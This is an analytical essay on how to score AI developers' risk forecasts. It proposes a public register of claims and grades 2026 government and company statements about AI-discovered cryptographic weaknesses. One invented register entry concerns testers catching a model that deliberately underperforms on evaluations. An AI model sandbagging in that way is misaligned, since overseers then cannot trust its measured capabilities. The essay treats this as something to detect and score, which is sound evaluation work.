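System cards occasionally contain forecasts. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards (ASL-3). Three months later, it applied them to Claude Opus 4. The forecast came true, but nobody can score it without knowing what probability "substantial" meant. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.16 if it meant 60% and 0.49 if it meant 30%. Anthropic also decided the outcome itself. It applied the safeguards because it could not rule out the danger, so the result doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

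OpenAI made a similar forecast the same month in the system card for its deep research tool. It wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that threshold in the near future. That July, OpenAI applied precautionary safeguards to ChatGPT agent, which was consistent with the forecast but did not show whether it was correct.

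In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to doing AI research without people, and that claim has held up. But in its May review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR's November estimate of the speed-up supports this objection, so METR had identified the more important question. METR also recommended that future staff surveys offer more precise answers than "unlikely", which would be easier to score.

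Anthropic has also started to publish dated safety goals. It calls them "not hard commitments" but says it "will openly grade" its progress against them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists one from February 19, 2026, for "world-class" internal red-teaming by January 1, 2027, which the company marked complete on October 6. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), staff also finished a promised report on data retention on March 29. It is easy to check whether a report exists, but "world-class" is a matter of opinion, and Anthropic judged its own work. The grades are useful for checking whether the company does what it planned, but they don't show how well it estimates danger.

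### Claims that outcomes cannot settle

A statement that a risk "cannot be ruled out" is compatible with any outcome, because the developer can say it warned of the harm if it occurs and only called it possible if it doesn't. The developer could instead commit to a probability for a specific test result, such as a 5% chance that novices using the model without safeguards will match specialists in a planned study by December.

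Even numerical forecasts are hard to score when the event is rare. Suppose two forecasters each assess 100 possible disasters, and one disaster happens. The forecaster who gave each a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0099, and the one who called them all impossible gets 0.0100, so the score barely separates a sensible forecaster from a reckless one. It also treats false alarms and missed warnings as equally bad, although, as Tetlock and Mellers point out, nobody would praise an analyst whose only mistake was failing to predict World War III. Developers should therefore make most of their scorable claims about more frequent events that come before a disaster, such as safeguard failures or attempted thefts of a model.

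A successful warning can also prevent the event that would have proved it right. Riehle recounts that in 2018 Martin Herem, the new commander of Estonia's armed forces, told his intelligence chief that "failure is written into your job description". If the chief warned of an attack and Estonia mobilised, the mobilisation might deter the enemy and make the warning look false.

AI safeguards can make a developer's risk forecast hard to score after the fact. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 20% chance of causing a disaster within a year without safeguards and a 2% chance with them. It adds the safeguards, and no disaster happens. That outcome was 98% likely if the developer was right and 100% likely if the model was never dangerous, so it is almost no evidence either way. The developer can still make separate claims that testers could check, such as what the model can do with its safeguards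 off and how often attackers get past them.

### A register of claims

A developer could collect its scorable claims in a public register. This example uses the three invented forecasts from the start of the section, all dated January 10.

| Claim | Probability | Judge and date | Later status | Withheld evidence and release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard survives 30 days of attacks | 90% | Outside laboratory, March 1 | True | Attack prompts, when the company replaces the safeguard |
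| The next model scores below experts in virology | 60% | Owner of the test, September 30 | False (model's score corrected on October 12 from 58% to 61%) | Questions, when the owner retires the test |
| Testers catch the model underperforming | 10% | Reviewer with access, December 31 | False | Detection method, reviewed every year |

The developer should name the judge when it makes the claim. It should never edit an old entry, and should instead add corrections beside the original text, with a date and a reason. Anthropic's goals archive is a partial model, since it keeps the original version of each goal. If an exact probability is too sensitive to publish, the developer could publish a range, along with a padded hash that commits it to the exact number.

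Some claims will turn out to be unclear. Scoring each one as 0.25 would give the developer a reason to write precisely, since it could no longer improve its average by making its riskiest claims vague. Regulators or reviewers with access should also choose some of the claims. Otherwise a developer could add 90 near-certainties at 99% to ten hard questions on which it did no better than a coin toss, and report an average of 0.025. Outsiders could forecast the same events, and comparing their scores with the developer's would show whether its private evidence improves its estimates.

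Each entry also needs a rule for releasing the evidence. Developers can publish details of a software flaw once users have had time to install the fix, and test questions once nobody uses the test. Trade secrets have no similar point at which they become safe to release, so the register could set a default period, such as two years, and require a new reason for any extension. Instructions for making a weapon may never be safe to publish, but a reviewer with access could confirm each year that the reason for withholding them still applies and that the hidden evidence matches the recorded result. The register should list overdue releases as prominently as false claims, because a developer that had misdescribed its evidence would have the most to gain from delay.

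## A worked case: the cryptography warnings of December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, US agencies and AI companies announced that AI had found weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day. They did not name the affected systems or describe the attacks. Two days before the first of these announcements, Anthropic had published other cryptographic findings in full. Many readers confused the two sets of findings, which Anthropic and OpenAI say are unrelated. Outsiders could check only the published findings and had to take the rest on trust.

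### Rumours and a review group

Rumours that AI had broken common encryption spread in late November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk came from readers who mistook a prediction by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for inside knowledge. Aaronson had written that AI laboratories were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and had predicted that some of their algorithms would break cryptography in current use.

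That weekend, 21 cryptographers launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess new attacks and advise on how to disclose them. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reports that Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group on social media. His post encouraged more speculation, and he had to explain that CIRG was independent of Anthropic and that the post was not a hint. The group had not said how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority.

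The people who suspected something was coming were right, although they had no good evidence of what it was. Anthropic had sent several CIRG members a set of results on November 16.

### The findings that Anthropic published

Anthropic released those results on November 30, with proofs that anyone can check using the Lean software. The results concern lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST, the US standards agency, based several of its post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, on lattices. The NIST versions have extra algebraic structure that makes them more efficient, and unreleased Claude models found a quantum attack that exploits that structure.

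The attack's running time grows much more slowly with the size of the lattice than cryptographers had expected. As a simplified illustration, suppose the attack takes n^(log₂ n) steps on a lattice of size n. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. If the attack took 2ⁿ steps, the same doubling would raise the number from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

The real attack also has an enormous fixed overhead. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the NIST standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. For comparison, the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The standards also keep n fixed at 256 and gain security by using more blocks of that size, so the attack's slow growth in n doesn't directly help an attacker. The group expected others to improve the attack but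 recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because quantum computers could break the older systems much more easily.

This is a good reviewers' statement. CIRG said when its members had received the results and disclosed that they had used AI models to help estimate the attack's cost. It also identified which claims were Anthropic's own, such as that Anthropic had found no better attacks using ordinary computers. It did not say which members had read the papers or what rights Anthropic had over the text, but these gaps matter little when any cryptographer can read the papers and repeat the assessment.

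CIRG also urged AI laboratories to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort each had taken. This information would let outsiders weigh the successes against the failures.

### Two US statements on one day

On December 2, the NSA issued a press release, which the trade site Design & Reuse reprinted as *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*. The same day, the NSA published a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Both texts use "SI" ("super intelligence") to mean advanced AI.

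| | NSA press release | Three-agency statement |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems | Industry and the public |
| Source of the threat | AI companies' discoveries, together with quantum computers | Recent AI advances alone |
| Assessment | A "significant threat" | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" |
| Advice | Speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately | Work together to upgrade quickly |

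The two assessments differ in scope and do not conflict. A threat can be significant long before it is immediate. As the NSA noted, adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. Suppose a ministry needs its messages to stay secret for ten years and takes three years to change its encryption, and a practical attack arrives in eight years. Adversaries who stored the messages it sent just before the change will be able to read them for the last five of those ten years. The ministry should therefore hurry, even though nobody can read its messages today.

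The three-agency wording is also weaker than it looks, because the agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread. That does not rule out an immediate threat to a few targets or a widespread one in a few years. The agencies gave no likelihood, time frame or confidence level. ODNI's rules on stating uncertainty apply to intelligence assessments, not press releases, but readers of these texts needed the same information.

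The agencies would have prevented much of the confusion if they had added one sentence to both texts, saying that they knew of no present danger to ordinary users but that any information needing to stay secret for years was already at risk.

Readers also couldn't tell whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA had not identified the companies or algorithms, or said whether the discoveries went beyond what was already public. The best clue was the NSA's technical guidance, which left the lattice standards unchanged.

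### From "impact" to "broken"

The NSA wrote that the discoveries "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The next day, Tangermann (2026) published an article in Futurism under the headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*. The headline changed "impact" to "broken" and "some" to "major", and the rest of it turned advice to the operators of sensitive government networks into an order for everyone to abandon the affected systems. The article itself was more careful and noted that no AI company had announced such a breakthrough.

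*US govt and AI companies just sounded the alarm on security systems* (Simons, 2026) made a smaller mistake by attributing the "significant" threat to the AI discoveries alone. The NSA had described the threat from the discoveries "alongside" existing concerns about quantum computers.

The journalists were responsible for their wording, but "impact" made exaggeration easy because it covers almost any loss of security. Suppose the best known attack on a system needs 2¹²⁸ operations, and an attacker has a machine that performs a billion billion operations a second. The phrase "impact the security" would cover a discovery that cuts the work to 2¹²⁰, which makes the attack 256 times faster but still leaves it taking about 42 billion years. It would also cover a discovery that cuts the work to 2⁸⁰, which would let the attacker finish in two weeks.

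Specialists had to guess too. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several of their reactions. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also thought the attack ran on ordinary computers, since nobody had reported a big advance in quantum computers. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been "briefed on something" and advised people to assume the problem affected anything that used elliptic curves or RSA, another common cryptographic system.

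Valsorda may be right, but the guidance is weak evidence for his view. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA did not call any of the methods on its removal list broken or weakened, and had not approved any of them for national security systems anyway. The agency suggested that larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might serve as a stopgap.

### Grading the companies' statement

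On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that the government had been referring to the two companies' discoveries, which they said were separate from the lattice papers. The table shows grades for what they told readers.

| Element | What the companies gave | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet", with no indication of severity | Partial |
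| Likelihood | Not "an immediate threat to the public", with no probability or period | Missing |
| Confidence | Nothing | Missing |
| Source description | Researchers testing unreleased models, with no account of how anyone checked the results | Partial |
| Independence | The companies made their findings "separately", but may or may not have found the same weaknesses | Partial |
| Affected systems | Not NIST's post-quantum standards; no list of those affected | Partial |
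| Method | Withheld, and the companies said so | Good |
| Timing | "In recent months", and reported "promptly"; exact dates withheld | Partial |
| Outside review | Consultation with the government, but no named reviewer or verdict | Missing |
| Costly action | Their own migration brought forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027 | Good |
| What would change the judgment | Nothing | Missing |

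The companies' early migration is the best evidence in the statement. It will be expensive, and outsiders can check part of it, because anyone who connects to a company's servers can see which key-exchange methods they accept. The migration is not conclusive evidence, because quantum computers would have forced the companies to replace these systems eventually, but they had little reason to hurry this much over a trivial finding.

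The word "separately" needed more explanation. If both companies found the same weakness without sharing information, it is more likely to be real, but a third laboratory is also more likely to find it. If they found different weaknesses, neither has confirmed the other's work. The overlap would also help readers estimate how many weaknesses remain. Suppose each company found four. If three were the same, the overlap method used earlier for reviewers suggests a total of about five, all of which they have already found. If only one was the same, the estimated total is 16, of which they have found seven. The companies could have published these counts without naming any system.

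Endorsements from other companies add little evidence. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a statement on December 2 supporting the government's advice. Most of the signatories may have known only what the two laboratories or the government told them. Some also stood to gain from the alarm. Tangermann reports that Cloudflare's shares rose by more than 10% and Anthropic's by more than 5% after the warning. However, the December 5 statement played down the immediate danger, which a company trying to profit from fear would have been less likely to do.

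The best outside support came from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the NSA briefed the centre and that its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and "valid" but not an immediate threat. Whitehouse has no obvious financial interest in the claim, but readers don't know whether his staff checked the mathematics or relied on the NSA. He also spoke of one discovery, while the companies wrote of "weaknesses", so it is unclear how far his assessment covers their findings.

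The companies also left out an important fact, which was that AI cryptography research had been paused. They wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities to give defenders time, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. The next day, Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to Faisal's account of that report in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026), Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. The companies may distinguish between testing a model and doing research with it, but a reader of their statement would not have guessed that the research had stopped.

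### How much secrecy was justified

The case for withholding the methods is strong. Maintainers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, but when the underlying mathematics is weak, users have to replace the whole system, and some devices can't accept an update at all. An executive order in June gave US agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. If the companies published a working attack, anyone with a store of old messages could start reading them, and no later upgrade would make those messages secret again.

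Keeping the findings inside the companies also carries a risk of theft. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an Axios report that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. That risk is a reason to store fewer copies and protect them better, but it also gives the companies a reason not to circulate the findings widely among reviewers.

The rumours are some reason to say less at first. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. A company that announces a problem before it can say anything useful may only cause alarm. But by December 2 the government had chosen to speak, so the choice was between a vague warning and a clearer one.

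The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser takes a middle position in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports coordination with security agencies and accepts that disclosure may have to wait while people assess a discovery and prepare defences. But she distinguishes between delaying disclosure and slowing research, and doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

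Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in support of their research but did not mention that she attributes much of the strength of modern cryptography to open inquiry and independent review. The withheld findings have had neither in public. Her argument supports withholding findings temporarily more than it supports withholding them indefinitely.

The reported restrictions would go much further than withholding one set of results. According to the Reuters report, the NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive AI code-breaking work, limiting what commercial users can ask AI to do against encryption, and giving itself a first look at significant findings. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that limiting researchers' ability to find weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed.

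Clearances would also make independent review harder. At least five of the members CIRG lists work at institutions in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany or France, and would probably struggle to get an American clearance. The NSA is a poor sole reviewer because it collects foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it can benefit from a weakness others don't know about. In this case, it publicly urged people to replace the vulnerable systems, which counts in its favour.

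On balance, the companies were right to withhold the methods. Whether they should have withheld the names of the affected systems is harder to judge, because organisations need the names to decide what to replace first, but the names would also show other laboratories where to look. The names should be released once the most important systems have changed. There was no good security reason to withhold a likelihood, a confidence level or the existence of an outside review. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. The agencies and companies could have given that advice just as plainly.

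### Checks that would not name the weakness

Private review was the most practical option. Anthropic had just given CIRG members two weeks with the lattice results, so it knew suitable reviewers and had a recent precedent. Two or three of those members could have read both companies' withheld reports under strict security and published a few sentences on whether the weaknesses were real, whether the companies had found the same ones, and whether "not an immediate threat" was a fair summary. If the government objected to foreign reviewers, American members could have done the work, although readers abroad would have had more reason to doubt their conclusions.

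Hash commitments would have been useful and taken little effort. Each company could have published a padded hash of its findings before seeing the other's. If reviewers later opened both documents, they could compare what each company knew at that point. The government could also confirm when it received their reports.

A challenge problem would help only if the attack were practical. An outsider could secretly create test keys for ten different systems and later announce that the company had broken at least one, without saying which. If the attack requires too much computation to break full-size keys, the outsider could use smaller ones that existing methods can't break in the time allowed. A successful demonstration would be persuasive, but it could cause more alarm than the companies' statement did.

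A zero-knowledge proof could hide the system's name in a similar way. The company would prove that it has an attack on at least one system from a public list, and that the attack needs less than a stated amount of computing resources. It would first need to express the attack in a form that a program could check, and outsiders would need time to look for mistakes in that program, like the ones Trail of Bits found in Google's. Human reviewers would have been better for a warning that the government wanted to publish quickly.

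### A fuller statement

In the following illustrative redraft, the companies' discoveries and migration plans come from their real statement, and the research pause comes from Reuters. The likelihoods, confidence levels, reviewers, overlap and future commitments are invented. The redraft adds nothing about which systems are weak or how to attack them.

> In recent months, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models, and some of the weaknesses are the same. Neither company knew of the other's findings until both had reported to the US government, and neither has used the weaknesses against a system in real use. There is almost no chance (1–5%) that anyone will use them to read or forge the public's communications before 2028, but it is likely (55–80%) that someone outside our companies will find at least one of them by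 then. We have high confidence that the weaknesses are real, because three outside cryptographers checked our work. They read both companies' full reports and took no payment. We could remove technical details from their attached statement but could not change their conclusions. One of them thinks our 1–5% estimate is too low. We have low confidence in the basis for our two forecasts, because we do not know what other laboratories have tried. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. We are withholding our methods and the names of the affected systems because replacing those systems will take years. At the government's request, we have paused further research of this kind. We are moving our own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. We would raise our estimates if anyone published a similar attack, if we learned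 that someone had stolen our findings, or if a reviewer found a method needing far fewer resources. We will publish any change within a week and review this statement by June 30, 2027.

The forecast that someone else will find a weakness adds only a small risk of encouraging other laboratories to look, because the real statement already disclosed that two companies had succeeded and warned that American laboratories are not the only ones. The forecast also gives an organisation a much better reason to bring its own migration forward.

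If the companies could not truthfully write that they had worked independently, or that outsiders had checked the findings, they should have said so. If the government also asked them not to mention the research pause, they could have written that they were omitting some information about their research at the government's request.

The redraft would also be easier to score. By July 2027, outsiders could check at least part of the migration, and the reviewers could later report whether anyone had published one of the weaknesses, even without naming it. The forecast about misuse is harder to score because a spy agency that learns to read other people's messages will try to hide it.
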